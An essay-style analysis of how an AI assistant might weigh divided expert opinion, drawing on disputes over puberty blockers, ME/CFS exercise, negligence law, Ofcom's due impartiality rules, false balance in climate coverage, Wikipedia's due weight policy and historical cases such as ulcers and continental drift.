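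The bodies draw different conclusions from weak evidence. NHS England pays only for treatments with evidence that they work, are safe and are worth the cost, so weak evidence of benefit counts against the drugs. Its medical director for specialised services said, "We cannot say if they are harmful or effective" (Attitude's *NHS England pauses new prescriptions of cross-sex hormones for trans youth* (2026)). The Australian committee used GRADE and made a conditional recommendation, which means the right choice may differ between patients. NHMRC's *Frequently asked questions* adds that low certainty doesn't by itself show whether doctors should offer or withhold a treatment.

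They also disagree about what the drugs are for. Cass and HHS mainly ask whether patients end up with less distress and better mental health. The Australian committee says a young person doesn't have to be distressed to get care, and it gives weight to the kind of body they want. Blockers clearly stop unwanted physical changes, so they look more successful by the committee's standard. Because this disagreement is partly about values, trials that measure mental health can't settle it.

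Respecting a teenager's choice can conflict with protecting them from regret. Puberty is hard to reverse, so waiting can also do lasting harm to someone who would have chosen treatment. But a 13-year-old may not be able to judge what infertility would mean at 30. Marianne van der Loos and colleagues found in 2022 that 98% of 720 Dutch people who had started treatment in adolescence were still taking hormones. Supporters see this as a sign that few regret treatment. Critics reply that the Dutch clinics selected patients unusually carefully and that a prescription record doesn't measure regret. They also worry that blockers may make it harder to change course, since nearly everyone who starts them goes on to hormones. The Australian committee, by contrast, thinks blockers may give a questioning teenager "breathing space".

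Politics has affected both sides. President Trump commissioned the HHS report through an order that called these treatments "mutilation". Court documents released in 2024 show that the staff of a senior health official under President Biden had pressed WPATH to drop minimum ages from its 2022 guideline, and WPATH dropped them. HHS also accuses WPATH of suppressing systematic reviews and mismanaging conflicts of interest. California's health agency, in CalHHS (2026), defends the American guidelines as evidence-based and cites a 2025 report to Utah's Republican legislature that reached very different conclusions from HHS's.

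### Criticism of the Cass Review and the US report

Of 103 studies of puberty blockers and hormones, the Cass Review's York team used the 60 it rated as high or moderate quality, so some critics are wrong to say it threw out nearly every study that wasn't a blinded trial. Critics also say the review set a standard that few treatments in any field could meet, because doctors often prescribe on evidence of similar strength. That criticism is harder to answer. Weak evidence explains why Cass wanted more research, but a ban also requires a judgment that patients are better off without the drug in the meantime.

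AusPATH (2024), the Australian professional association for transgender health, objects that the Cass Review exaggerates the growth in referrals and wrongly implies that clinics rush patients into treatment. Referrals to the English clinic did rise, from under 250 in 2011–12 to more than 5,000 in 2021–22. The complaint about rushing may well be right for Australia, whose clinics Cass was not asked to examine.

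The trial has critics on both sides. Some think children should not take the drugs even for research. Transgender groups object that a teenager who can get blockers only by joining a study isn't choosing freely, as TGEU's *The UK puberty blocker trial is an ethical breach* argues at length. Cass answers that some young people might benefit, so doctors should test the drugs as they would any others (Lane, 2025, *Trial and tribulation*). She has also warned that more children will come to harm without the trial (Wetherill, 2026, *Hilary Cass says Pathways trial crucial for children's health*). That is a good reason to run a trial, but it doesn't show that the trial has to be the only way to get the drugs.

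NHS England's later reviews of hormones have also drawn complaints. TransActual (2026), a campaign group, says that 85 clinicians and academics wrote to object to the reviews' methods. It also says that the reviews duplicated the York review and another that was already under way.

HHS published its report on May 1, 2025, without naming the people who wrote it. The AAP replied within hours that the report "misrepresents the current medical consensus" and inaccurately cites the academy's policy (Fierce Healthcare's *HHS publishes systemic review undercutting gender-affirming care, criticizing medical associations*). WPATH complained that HHS had dismissed international guidelines without a new systematic review (quoted in Kiowa County Press' *HHS presses health care providers, hospitals to curb gender-affirming treatments for kids*). The American Psychiatric Association thought the methods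 weren't transparent enough.

That November HHS named the authors and published reviews by outside experts. A former president of the Endocrine Society wrote a largely positive one (The New York Sun's *Final Trump Administration Report Sharply Questions Benefits of Medical Gender Care*). According to HHS (2026), the AAP and the Endocrine Society had refused invitations to review the report. The authors also argued that better evidence of benefit would not be enough, because clinicians can't tell which children's distress will last (Fox News' *Schools, parents clash over gender identity, vaccines and more*).

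The report's summary of the evidence deserves to be taken seriously, because reviewers in other countries reached similar conclusions. Its preference for psychotherapy is less well supported. The York team found only ten studies of psychosocial support for these patients and rated nine low quality, so anyone who rejects drugs for lack of evidence should be cautious about recommending therapy as a proven alternative.

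### One parent's question under three rules

Suppose a parent asks whether their 13-year-old should take puberty blockers. An assistant could count the expert bodies on each side, follow the one in the parent's country, or rely on the best systematic review.

| Rule | Answer |
|---|---|
| Count the bodies | Yes, if a specialist team agrees after a careful assessment |
| Follow the national body | England: only in the trial. Germany: possibly. United States: no according to HHS, possibly according to the AAP |
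| Follow the best systematic review | Nobody knows whether they would help |

Counting medical societies favours treatment because the United States has many of them and most support it. But Healthcare Dive reports that the American Medical Association, the American Psychological Association and the AAP have all endorsed WPATH's recommendations. Unless each did its own review, their endorsements add much less than three independent judgments would. Counting national health authorities instead would give a much more cautious answer, and there is no neutral reason to prefer one count to the other.

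Under the national rule, parents learn what treatment they can get, but the assistant would have to change its account of the drugs when a family moves from Berlin to London. The rule can also fail within one country. A parent in Brisbane would hear from the NHMRC that blockers are an option, even though Queensland's government paused treatment for under-18s almost two years ago.

A systematic review is the best guide to the facts, though the assistant still has to choose one and keep up with new ones. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Pubertätsblockade scheint Depression und Suizidalität bei Trans-Jugendlichen zu reduzieren* (August 2026) reported that puberty blockers appear to reduce depression and suicidality. Assigned Media's *Irreversible Damage?* (2026), an article on a transgender news site, discusses a new review in *JAMA Pediatrics* and disputes claims of lasting harm. If new reviews rate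 the evidence of benefit as more certain than the York team did, the assistant should change its answer. But even an excellent review can't settle how a parent should weigh relief now against a risk to fertility later.

So the assistant should use the reviews for the facts, the national body to explain what is available, and the full range of expert bodies to judge which recommendations are reasonable.

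### A model answer for the parent

> Puberty blockers pause puberty, but most reviews have found the studies too weak to tell how much they help with distress or mental health. The drugs slow the strengthening of bones, and their long-term effects on fertility, sexual function and thinking are uncertain. Waiting has drawbacks too, because some changes of puberty are hard to reverse and can be very distressing. Medical bodies disagree about what to do in the meantime. The main US societies of children's doctors and hormone specialists support blockers for some adolescents after careful assessment, as do a guideline from Germany, Austria and Switzerland and draft advice in Australia. England offers them only in a clinical trial, and Sweden and Finland keep them for research or selected cases. If a specialist suggests blockers, you could ask what they should improve for your child, how the team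 will check bone health and what would make them stop. You could also ask about fertility, especially if hormones might follow. Your child can get help with anxiety, low mood or bullying now, whatever you decide. If your child talks about suicide, it's important to call a crisis line or the emergency services straight away. If you tell me where you live, I can tell you what is available there.

The answer begins with the evidence because the bodies agree on it most. It describes the risks of both treatment and waiting, since listing only one would push the parent towards a decision. It doesn't claim that blockers prevent suicide, which frightened parents often hear, because the York team found too little evidence to draw conclusions about it.

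HHS calls these treatments "sex-rejecting procedures", while supporters call them "gender-affirming care". A parent who hears either phrase can guess which side the speaker is on, so the answer just names the drugs. It also omits the lawsuits and the HHS report, which don't help a parent in most countries. An American parent would need to hear about HHS, Medicaid and state law. Roughly half the states ban these treatments for minors, and the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban in 2025.

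### Chickenpox vaccination and exercise for ME/CFS

The United States has recommended the chickenpox vaccine for all children since 1995, but Britain did not add it to the routine schedule until January 2026. British advisers accepted that the vaccine was safe and effective. They worried that if fewer children had chickenpox, adults would be exposed to the virus less often, lose some of their immunity and get more shingles, which the same virus causes. They also doubted that the vaccine was worth the cost. Later American data made the shingles concern much less plausible, and studies showed that severe chickenpox was more costly than the advisers had assumed.

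Following the national body works well for childhood vaccine schedules, because officials fit each schedule to local conditions and a child who follows parts of two schedules may miss a dose. If a parent asks why a cousin abroad gets an extra shot, the AI should give the local recommendation, explain the difference, and say clearly that the two countries don't disagree about safety.

The dispute over exercise for ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome) is about how to grade trials. In 2007 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the NHS in England, recommended graded exercise therapy, in which patients increase their activity by fixed steps. In October 2021 it told doctors not to offer such programmes. Its committee rated the evidence as low or very low quality, partly because patients knew which treatment they were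 getting and reported their own fatigue. Many trials also did not require patients to have post-exertional malaise, the worsening after effort that doctors now consider central to the illness. In surveys, many patients had said the therapy made them worse.

But in 2019 a Cochrane review of largely the same trials had concluded, with moderate certainty, that exercise probably reduces fatigue by the end of treatment. Several committee members resigned before NICE published its guideline, and leaders of some medical royal colleges objected to it. In 2023 Peter White, who had helped lead the largest trial of the therapy, and many colleagues accused NICE of departing from its normal methods. NICE staff defended the guideline the following year.

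Here an assistant can't simply follow the best systematic review, because the dispute is about how such reviews should be done. It should tell a patient that NICE advises against fixed increases in exercise and that some specialists still think supervised exercise helps some people. It should also ask whether effort makes the patient worse a day or two later. If it does, trials that were run without checking for this are a poor guide to their case, and following NICE's advice to stay within their energy limits is safer.

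### How negligence law treats divided opinion

Judges have long had to decide whether a doctor who sides with one part of a divided profession is negligent. In 1954 John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy in a London hospital without a muscle relaxant or restraints, and the convulsions fractured both his hips. Some doctors would have given the drug, but others thought it carried its own risks. The hospital won *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) after the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of skilled doctors accepts the practice, even if others disagree.

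The Bolam test is close to the permissive version of the consensus criterion, and its weakness is that a group of doctors could protect a bad practice just by continuing it. The House of Lords limited the test in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy had suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when a nurse called, and experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube in his airway. The Lords held that a court can reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, and that the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. They still found for the hospital, and judges have seldom used this power since.

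Many American courts had a similar "respectable minority" rule, but they disagreed about how large the minority had to be. In 1967 a federal court in Arizona accepted 65 doctors across the country as enough for an unusual treatment of whiplash, though it held the defendant liable because he had departed from their method. In 1977 the Texas Supreme Court refused to count supporters and asked instead what a reasonable and prudent doctor would do. In 1992 Pennsylvania's highest court required a "considerable number" of respected professionals.

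The limit in *Bolitho* is more useful to an assistant than any of these numbers. Before presenting a body's advice as reasonable, the assistant can check whether the body considered the main risks on both sides and whether its recommendation follows from its own account of the evidence. The English and Australian positions on blockers conflict, but both pass this test. A clinic that promised parents a proven cure would fail it, no matter how many other clinics promised the same.

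An official guideline can also affect whether prescribing a treatment counts as negligent. Gender Clinic News, a newsletter critical of youth transition, reported in *High-risk meds* that an Australian review panel thought doctors who prescribed puberty blockers were unlikely to be negligent because so many colleagues supported the practice. Its article *Risky business* quotes a personal injury lawyer who expected this defence to weaken if the NHMRC contradicted the existing guidance. The NHMRC's November 2026 draft did not contradict it, so the defence is probably stronger now.

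Negligence law is less tolerant about what doctors tell their patients. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not warned a woman with diabetes of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The baby was badly injured. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose any risk a reasonable patient would care about, and any reasonable alternative, even if a responsible body of doctors would not have disclosed them. *Montgomery* is the closer precedent for an assistant, which gives information rather than treatment. The assistant may say that one body's advice is better supported, but it should include the risks and alternatives that another responsible body would mention.

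## Giving minority views their due weight: lessons from broadcasting

Clearly, an answer about puberty blockers should include what a responsible medical body advises. It is harder to decide how to treat a view held by three climate scientists, or by many voters but almost no scientists. British broadcasters have worked on this problem for decades under the due impartiality rule, which Parliament requires and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces.

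### What "due" means

*Section five* of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". Broadcasters therefore don't have to give every view equal time or include every argument, and Ofcom stressed in a 2023 letter that the rule is not "a mathematical construct". How much weight each side should get depends on the topic, the type of programme, what the audience expects and how clearly the programme signals its approach.

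In news, Ofcom's impartiality duty covers every subject, and the facts must also be duly accurate. In other programmes, it covers only political and industrial controversies and current public policy. Presenters of those programmes may give their own opinions if other views are also adequately represented. On major matters, the programmes must include "an appropriately wide range of significant views". Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) explains that broadcasters don't always need to include an opposing view that conflicts with established fact. It gives the science of human-caused global warming as an example of a "broadly settled" issue.

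A settled question is not a controversy, so outside the news a programme can attack the science without including anyone who defends it. Channel 4 did this in *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a 2007 documentary that, according to Ofcom (2008), sought to challenge the theory that humans are the main cause of warming. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the impartiality rule didn't apply to most of the programme. Channel 4 broke it only in the part about policy.

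An AI developer should therefore put accuracy first. Due weight divides space among views that have some support, but it does not stop a false claim that appears alone.

### The BBC's two interviews with Lord Lawson

The best-known criticism of false balance at the BBC is in the BBC Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011). The Trust, then the BBC's governing body, commissioned the geneticist Steve Jones to assess the coverage. Jones praised most of it but complained, according to Chemistry World, that an "over-rigid" approach to impartiality sometimes gave "undue attention to marginal opinion". To illustrate this, he imagined a mathematician who has discovered that 2 + 2 = 4, an activist who insists the answer is 5, and a presenter who concludes that it is something like 4.5 but the debate goes on.

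In February 2014 the *Today* programme, BBC radio's main morning news show, interviewed Brian Hoskins, a leading climate scientist, alongside Lord Lawson, a former chancellor who chaired the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a think tank sceptical of climate policy. The BBC later upheld a complaint that the item had put the two men's views on the same footing. *BBC News sticking two fingers up to management* (Ponsford, 2014) reports that in March 2014 Jones accused BBC News of "sticking two fingers up" at its own management over his review.

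*Today* interviewed Lawson again on August 10, 2017, about the economics of renewable energy, this time without a scientist. He said that all the experts agreed extreme weather had not increased, and that official figures showed the average world temperature had fallen slightly over ten years. Both claims were false. The presenter called the second "an argument on both sides" and returned to the economics.

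Leaving out Hoskins avoided the appearance of a debate between equals, but it also left nobody to correct Lawson. Ofcom (2018) found that the programme had broken the accuracy rule. It was most concerned that the BBC had made similar mistakes twice, since neither introduction made clear that Lawson held a minority view of the science.

Ofcom did not object to the BBC inviting Lawson, and it cleared what he said about energy costs. The BBC's environment analyst had concluded that Al Gore was right about energy subsidies worldwide and Lawson was right about those in Britain. So Lawson's view of climate science was fringe but his view of the economics was reasonable, and the BBC needed to treat those views differently.

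The BBC corrected Lawson at 6:50 a.m. the next day, although the interview had aired after 8:30 a.m. Ofcom thought this was not ideal, because many people listen at the same time each morning, though it found no breach of the rule on corrections. An AI assistant can make the same mistake by putting a false claim in its first paragraph and the correction in its last.

In a September 2018 briefing on climate coverage, the BBC told its journalists that they didn't need a denier for balance, just as a football report doesn't need someone to deny the score. Sceptics could still take part in debates about how fast the climate will change or what governments should do, provided the presenter knew their position and could challenge it.

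### Complaints in 2025 and 2026

Ofcom has rarely enforced its rules on climate coverage. It investigated only two climate broadcasts in almost 20 years, according to a campaign group quoted in The Ecologist's *Ofcom 'investigating climate denial'*. Late in 2025, campaigners complained about five programmes on Talk, a radio and online video channel owned by News UK. In one, a guest said that "obviously CO₂ is not a threat to the planet", according to Good Law Project (2026), which took up the complaints.

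Ofcom at first declined to investigate any of the five. In March 2026 it changed its mind about two and stood by its decision on the other three, including the one with the remark about CO₂. It explained in *Various programmes on Talk, 21 October* (2026) that the cases raised new questions about long discussion programmes. Good Law Project has since begun raising money to challenge the regulator in court.

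In May Ofcom upheld a complaint from the Met Office, the national weather service, about a Talk programme that accused it of making up temperature data. Ofcom found that the programme had treated the Met Office unfairly, but declined to rule on whether the accusation was true (Byline Times' *Ofcom Upholds Met Office Complaint Against Talk TV* (2026)). Bob Ward of the London School of Economics complained that Ofcom applies a very lax test of whether a current affairs programme misleads its audience.

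Programmes do sometimes fail the test. In 2023 Ofcom found that GB News, a right-leaning channel, had materially misled viewers about COVID-19 boosters. The presenter Mark Steyn had compared deaths among people with and without a third dose and blamed the vaccine for the difference, without allowing for differences in age and health between the groups.

The courts have limited Ofcom's powers in one case and supported the regulator in another. In 2025 the High Court held that Ofcom can't treat one programme as both news and current affairs, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025). On December 4, 2026 the court upheld a £100,000 fine on GB News over a question-and-answer programme with Rishi Sunak, then prime minister (RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026)). AI answers aren't divided into these genres, and users can't be expected to tell when an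 answer has moved from news to comment, so the duty of accuracy should cover the whole answer.

### How newspapers balanced climate change

The classic study of false balance is *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff. They took a random sample of 636 articles on global warming published from 1988 to 2002 in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*, and classified them by how they treated the human contribution to warming.

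| Treatment of the human contribution | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to both views | 52.7% |
| Both views, with more stress on the human contribution | 35.3% |
| Mostly doubt about the human contribution | 6.2% |
| Only the human contribution | 5.9% |

Boykoff and Boykoff criticised the articles in the first row. The earlier ones are easier to defend. The IPCC did not report a "discernible human influence" on the climate until 1995, so a reporter in 1990 had good reason to include doubts. The second row is closer to due weight.

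Coverage has improved much since then. Maxwell Boykoff found that by 2005 American newspapers no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus. Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) examined 4,856 articles published in five countries from 2005 to 2019 and judged about 90% of them accurate on whether humans cause climate change, though some conservative papers did noticeably worse.

Derek Koehler (2016) showed people how many economists on a panel had taken each side of various questions. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side, and they were worse at telling the questions with strong agreement from those with little, even though they had seen the numbers. Stating the share of experts on each side, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest, therefore helps less if the assistant then gives each side one argument of similar length.

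### When the charge of false balance shuts people out

After the 2014 ruling, Lawson wrote in the *Daily Mail* that the BBC had banned him. The BBC denied it, and its 2017 invitation to him supports the denial. In its reply to Ofcom, the BBC said it doesn't exclude minority views but tries not to treat them as equal to the scientific consensus. It also defended inviting Lawson in principle, because the US administration broadly shared his view of the economics.

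Roger Pielke, the political scientist who described the honest broker, has a better case. In March 2014 he wrote on the news site FiveThirtyEight, then owned by the sports broadcaster ESPN, that disasters were costing more because people had more property at risk, not because of climate change. Pielke accepts that humans are warming the planet, and the IPCC had reached a similar conclusion about disaster costs, although it did not rule out a role for climate change. Critics nevertheless attacked him as a source of misinformation. The site's editor, Nate Silver, reasonably responded by commissioning a rebuttal from a climate scientist. But Pielke soon stopped writing for the site, and a leaked email later showed the editor of a campaigning website taking credit for that.

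The critics had judged the person more than the claim. Lawson made the opposite mistake in 2017 when he cited Pielke as proof that extreme weather in general had not increased.

Some disputes in 2026 also mix good and bad criticism. In September Ofcom began investigating a Talk programme in which a guest from Lawson's foundation called a high-emissions climate scenario, RCP 8.5, "junk" and the presenter agreed (The New World's *How toxic Talk become Britain's most investigated channel* (2026)). Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, mainstream climate researchers, had argued in *Nature* in 2020 that presenting this scenario as the likely future was misleading. An assistant should include their criticism when a user asks about RCP 8.5, and add that the criticism gives no reason to doubt that emissions warm the planet.

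Others object to any such regulation. The American law professor Jonathan Turley called Ofcom part of a "British censorship system" after it began investigating GB News over an interview in which President Trump called climate change a hoax (Turley (2026), in *British Ofcom Investigates Airing of Trump Interview Calling Climate Change a “Hoax”*). A president's views are news, and Ofcom's code allows a channel to broadcast them. The dispute is about whether the channel must also challenge them or include other views.

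### Wikipedia counts published sources

Wikipedia's volunteer editors can't check each other's credentials, so they weigh views by what reliable sources have published. Under their due weight policy, articles should cover all significant views in proportion to their prominence in those sources, rather than their popularity with editors or the public. The policy includes a test from co-founder Jimmy Wales. If most experts hold a view, it should be easy to find in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, it should be easy to name prominent supporters. If only a tiny minority holds it, it generally doesn't belong in the encyclopedia, except perhaps in its own article.

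The article on the Earth therefore doesn't mention modern believers in a flat Earth. A separate article describes their ideas in detail and makes clear that scientists reject them. Under the guideline on fringe theories, editors rely on independent sources to decide whether a theory is notable, so its supporters can't get it an article just by writing a lot about it.

An AI assistant can apply the same test quickly, and naming supporters helps keep out views that nobody holds. But published sources can share one origin, as when Wikipedia articles repeated Monsanto's ghostwritten review. Published sources also lag behind expert opinion, which matters most for new findings.

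### Choices for an AI answer

The assistant first has to decide whether to mention a minority view at all. It has reason to do so if experts support the view, or if the user has probably heard it and will wonder why the answer omits it.

| View | Mention it unasked? | Space |
|---|---|---|
| A real share of experts hold it | Yes | Enough for its main argument |
| A few qualified people hold it | If it could affect the user's decision, or is in the news | A sentence or two |
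| Many people but almost no experts hold it | If the user has probably met it | Enough to explain why experts reject it |
| Hardly anyone holds it | No | None |

OpenAI asks that views get attention in proportion to their acceptance and evidence. This can't be taken literally, because a view with 3% support would get six words of a 200-word answer. A popular but mistaken view sometimes needs more space than a respectable minority view, because explaining why it is wrong takes longer than stating it.

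When an assistant mentions a minority view, it should say how much support the view has among experts, preferably in the same sentence. "Some scientists say" could describe three people or half a profession. "A few researchers argue this, but most think the data don't support it" is better, and a number is better still if a good survey exists. The assistant should also explain why most experts disagree, because just saying that a view is unpopular sounds dismissive. Ofcom's guidance warns presenters against including other views only to dismiss them, and users will notice when an assistant does this.

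Suppose someone asks whether the Sun is causing global warming. A bad answer might be:

> Scientists have proposed several explanations for global warming. Many believe that greenhouse gases from human activity are the main cause. Others point to the Sun, whose output varies and has affected the climate in the past. Both sides cite published research, and the debate continues.

Each sentence is defensible by itself, but a reader would think that experts are evenly divided. A better answer would be:

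> No. The Sun's output hasn't risen since satellites began measuring it in 1978, but the world has warmed by about 0.9°C. A stronger Sun would also warm the upper atmosphere, but it has cooled, as scientists expect from greenhouse gases. The Sun probably added a little to the warming of the early twentieth century. A few researchers think it still plays a large part, but most climate scientists find their evidence weak.

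If the user asks instead for the best case that the Sun is responsible, the sceptics' argument should take up most of the answer. Ofcom allows something similar in "personal view" programmes, as long as the broadcaster signals at the outset what they are:

> Few climate scientists accept this, but the best case for it starts from a gap in the data. Nobody measured the Sun's output from space before 1978, so researchers estimate earlier output from sunspots and other traces. Some of these estimates vary much more over time than the ones the IPCC relies on. A few researchers have compared them with temperature records from rural weather stations and found that the two rise and fall together fairly well. They argue that growing cities have distorted the other records. The main objections are that the oceans, where there are no cities, have warmed too, and that the match depends heavily on which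 solar estimate you choose.

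## When the consensus was wrong, and how often that happens

An assistant that gives a minority view one sentence or none will sometimes leave out the right answer. The two most common examples are stomach ulcers, which most doctors blamed on acid and stress until researchers showed that bacteria cause most of them, and continental drift, which most American geologists dismissed for about 40 years. The popular versions of both stories contain mistakes that matter for the consensus criterion.

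### Bacteria and ulcers

Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or the first part of the intestine. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. His method was unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacteria that live there. According to the usual account, his study convinced doctors that nothing could survive in stomach acid, and the search for a bacterial cause of ulcers stopped for nearly 30 years.

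Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, reviewed earlier papers to check whether Palmer ended the search for a bacterial cause of ulcers. Of 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. Hardly anyone was still looking for a bacterial cause, so Palmer can't have ended the search. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others couldn't reproduce their results. Surgeons could treat ulcers fairly well by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Ulcers also became much more common among soldiers in the Second World War, which made stress a plausible cause.

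Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed the bacteria in 1979, and Barry Marshall, a young doctor, joined him in 1981. In 1984 they reported in the *Lancet* on 100 patients. All 13 with intestinal ulcers had the bacteria, as did most of those with stomach ulcers. But the bacteria might have infected tissue that was already damaged, so in mid-1984 Marshall drank a culture of them.

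After drinking the bacteria, Marshall developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, and recovered within about two weeks. His experiment showed that the bacteria could inflame a healthy stomach, but it did not settle whether they caused ulcers. Popular accounts exaggerate the result. According to the full headline of *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth* (Weintraub, 2010), Marshall gave himself an ulcer. *The Bacteria and "The Guinea Pig Doctor"*, from the American Museum of Natural History, credits the experiment with proving that antibiotics cure ulcers.

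Clinical trials showed that stomach and duodenal ulcers returned far less often after treatment cleared the bacterium Helicobacter pylori. In a 1988 trial by Marshall and colleagues, ulcers returned within a year in 21% of the patients who had lost the bacteria and 84% of those who still had them. An Austrian trial in 1993 found recurrence in 8% of patients given antibiotics and 86% of those given a placebo. In February 1994, a consensus panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection.

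Official advice changed ten years after the first full paper, which is not obviously slow. The physician Kimball Atwood argued in 2004 that gastroenterologists had accepted the bacterial theory of ulcers about as fast as the evidence justified. The old view, that acid caused ulcers, was also partly right. Drugs that reduce acid heal ulcers, and doctors still prescribe them alongside antibiotics.

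### Can early agreement stop a search?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used the ulcer story in a 2010 paper on the benefits of temporary disagreement. In his model, each scientist repeatedly tests whichever of two treatments looks better so far. If they all see each other's results, a run of bad luck can make them all give up the better treatment at once, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Groups that share less take longer but reach the right answer more often, and stubborn scientists have a similar effect.

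In a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman says disagreement should last long enough that people "do not discard theories too quickly", but not so long that they never settle on one. Limited information sharing and stubbornness each help on their own, but a group with both stays divided for too long.

Radomski and colleagues object that the ulcer case doesn't fit, because the bacterial idea had faded before Palmer's result could spread. They add that a widely read mistake has more readers who might catch it. They think whole fields rarely drop the better theory and usually split instead.

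The model may fit AI assistants better than 1950s medicine. If every young gastroenterologist asks the same assistant and hears that bacteria can't live in the stomach, fewer of them will look for bacteria there. Šešelja and Straßer conclude in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that the hypothesis still deserved research in the 1950s. An assistant should answer a researcher choosing a project differently from a patient, because the patient wants to know what is probably true and the researcher wants to know what is worth testing. An unlikely idea can be worth testing if it would matter a lot and hardly anyone is working on it.

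### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single mass and later moved apart. South America and Africa fit together, and rocks on the two sides of the Atlantic match. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small freshwater reptile, occur only in southern Africa and South America. Ancient ice sheets had left traces in India and other warm places, which made sense if those lands had once been together near the South Pole.

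Wegener's explanation of how continents move was much weaker. He suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, which the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated were far too small. Wegener also relied on poor measurements that put Greenland's westward movement at tens of metres a year, when the true figure is about two centimetres.

The published papers from a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists in New York ranged from support for continental drift to scorn. The organiser, Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, favoured the theory, but most of the Americans opposed it. Some accounts treat the meeting as the point at which the theory was rejected. Abroad, Wegener had serious supporters, including Émile Argand in Switzerland, Arthur Holmes in Britain and Alexander du Toit in South Africa, who compared the rocks on both sides of the South Atlantic.

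By the end of the 1920s, Holmes had suggested that slow currents of hot rock inside the Earth could carry the continents, which is roughly the modern explanation. So the lack of a mechanism can't fully explain why geologists rejected drift. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), Naomi Oreskes points out that geologists had accepted the ice ages without knowing what caused them. She argues that American geologists objected largely because drift conflicted with their ideas about how to do geology. They thought a careful scientist should collect observations and weigh several hypotheses, and Wegener seemed to have started from a grand theory and looked for support.

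New measurements settled the matter. Many rocks keep a trace of the Earth's magnetic field from the time they formed. In the 1950s, researchers found that European and North American rocks implied different past positions for the magnetic pole, and that most of the difference disappeared if the Atlantic had once been closed. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained magnetic stripes on the sea floor as the result of new crust spreading outwards from ridges, and by the end of the decade most geologists accepted that continents move. Wegener was right that continents move but wrong to think that they plough through the ocean floor, because continents and ocean floor are carried along together on moving plates.

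### What an assistant would have told people at the time

Nobody surveyed these experts, so the table depends on guesses about their views.

| Date and experts | Strict version (90%) | Permissive version (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1930, American geologists | Probably fixed continents only | Fixed continents, perhaps drift |
| 1930, geologists worldwide | No consensus | Both |
| 1984, gastroenterologists | No role for bacteria | No role for bacteria |
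| 1990, gastroenterologists | No consensus | Both |

For drift, the choice of experts matters more than the threshold. A developer who asked geologists in several countries would have found the disagreement.

For ulcers in 1984, even the permissive version fails, because a few people in Perth were nowhere near 5% of the world's gastroenterologists. They were qualified, though, and their finding could affect patients' decisions, which is a good enough reason to give a small minority a sentence. A patient in 1984 could have heard this:

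> Drugs that reduce stomach acid heal most ulcers, but the ulcers often come back after treatment stops. Doctors don't fully understand why some people get ulcers. Two researchers in Australia recently found bacteria in most of the ulcer patients they examined. Nobody knows yet whether the bacteria cause ulcers.

Every sentence was true in 1984 and would still have been defensible in 1994. The answer avoids the mistake because it separates the well-tested claim that the drugs heal ulcers from the less certain claim about what causes them.

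### Counting medical reversals

People remember the cases of ulcers and continental drift partly because such cases are unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often experts are wrong. Medicine has better figures. In *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed 2,044 articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010, of which 363 tested a practice doctors already used. The results contradicted the practice in 146 articles, supported it in 138 and were inconclusive in 79.

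| The 146 reversals as a share of | Percentage |
|---|---|
| Articles testing an established practice (363) | 40% |
| Articles about any medical practice (1,344) | 11% |
| All articles examined (2,044) | 7% |

Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) later found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials in three leading journals, or 13%. Many of those trials tested new treatments, so the 13% is not evidence that reversals had become rarer since the first study.

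These percentages don't measure the share of medicine that doesn't work, because researchers seldom pay for a large trial of something nobody doubts, such as insulin for type 1 diabetes, and editors at leading journals prefer surprising results. A common practice can also lack solid evidence or an expert consensus. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised, with little evidence, keeping peanuts from children at high risk of allergy until they were three. It dropped the advice in 2008. In a 2015 trial of 640 high-risk infants, 17% of those who avoided peanuts were allergic at age five, compared with 3% of those who ate them. An assistant that had given the evidence grade along with the advice would have warned parents that the advice might change.

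### Has a solid consensus ever been overturned?

Peter Vickers argues that no scientific claim has ever been overturned after passing his threshold of 95% agreement among scientists. The histories of continental drift and ulcers don't clearly refute him. Geologists in different countries disagreed about drift, and doctors in the 1950s thought that ulcers had several causes, including heredity and personality.

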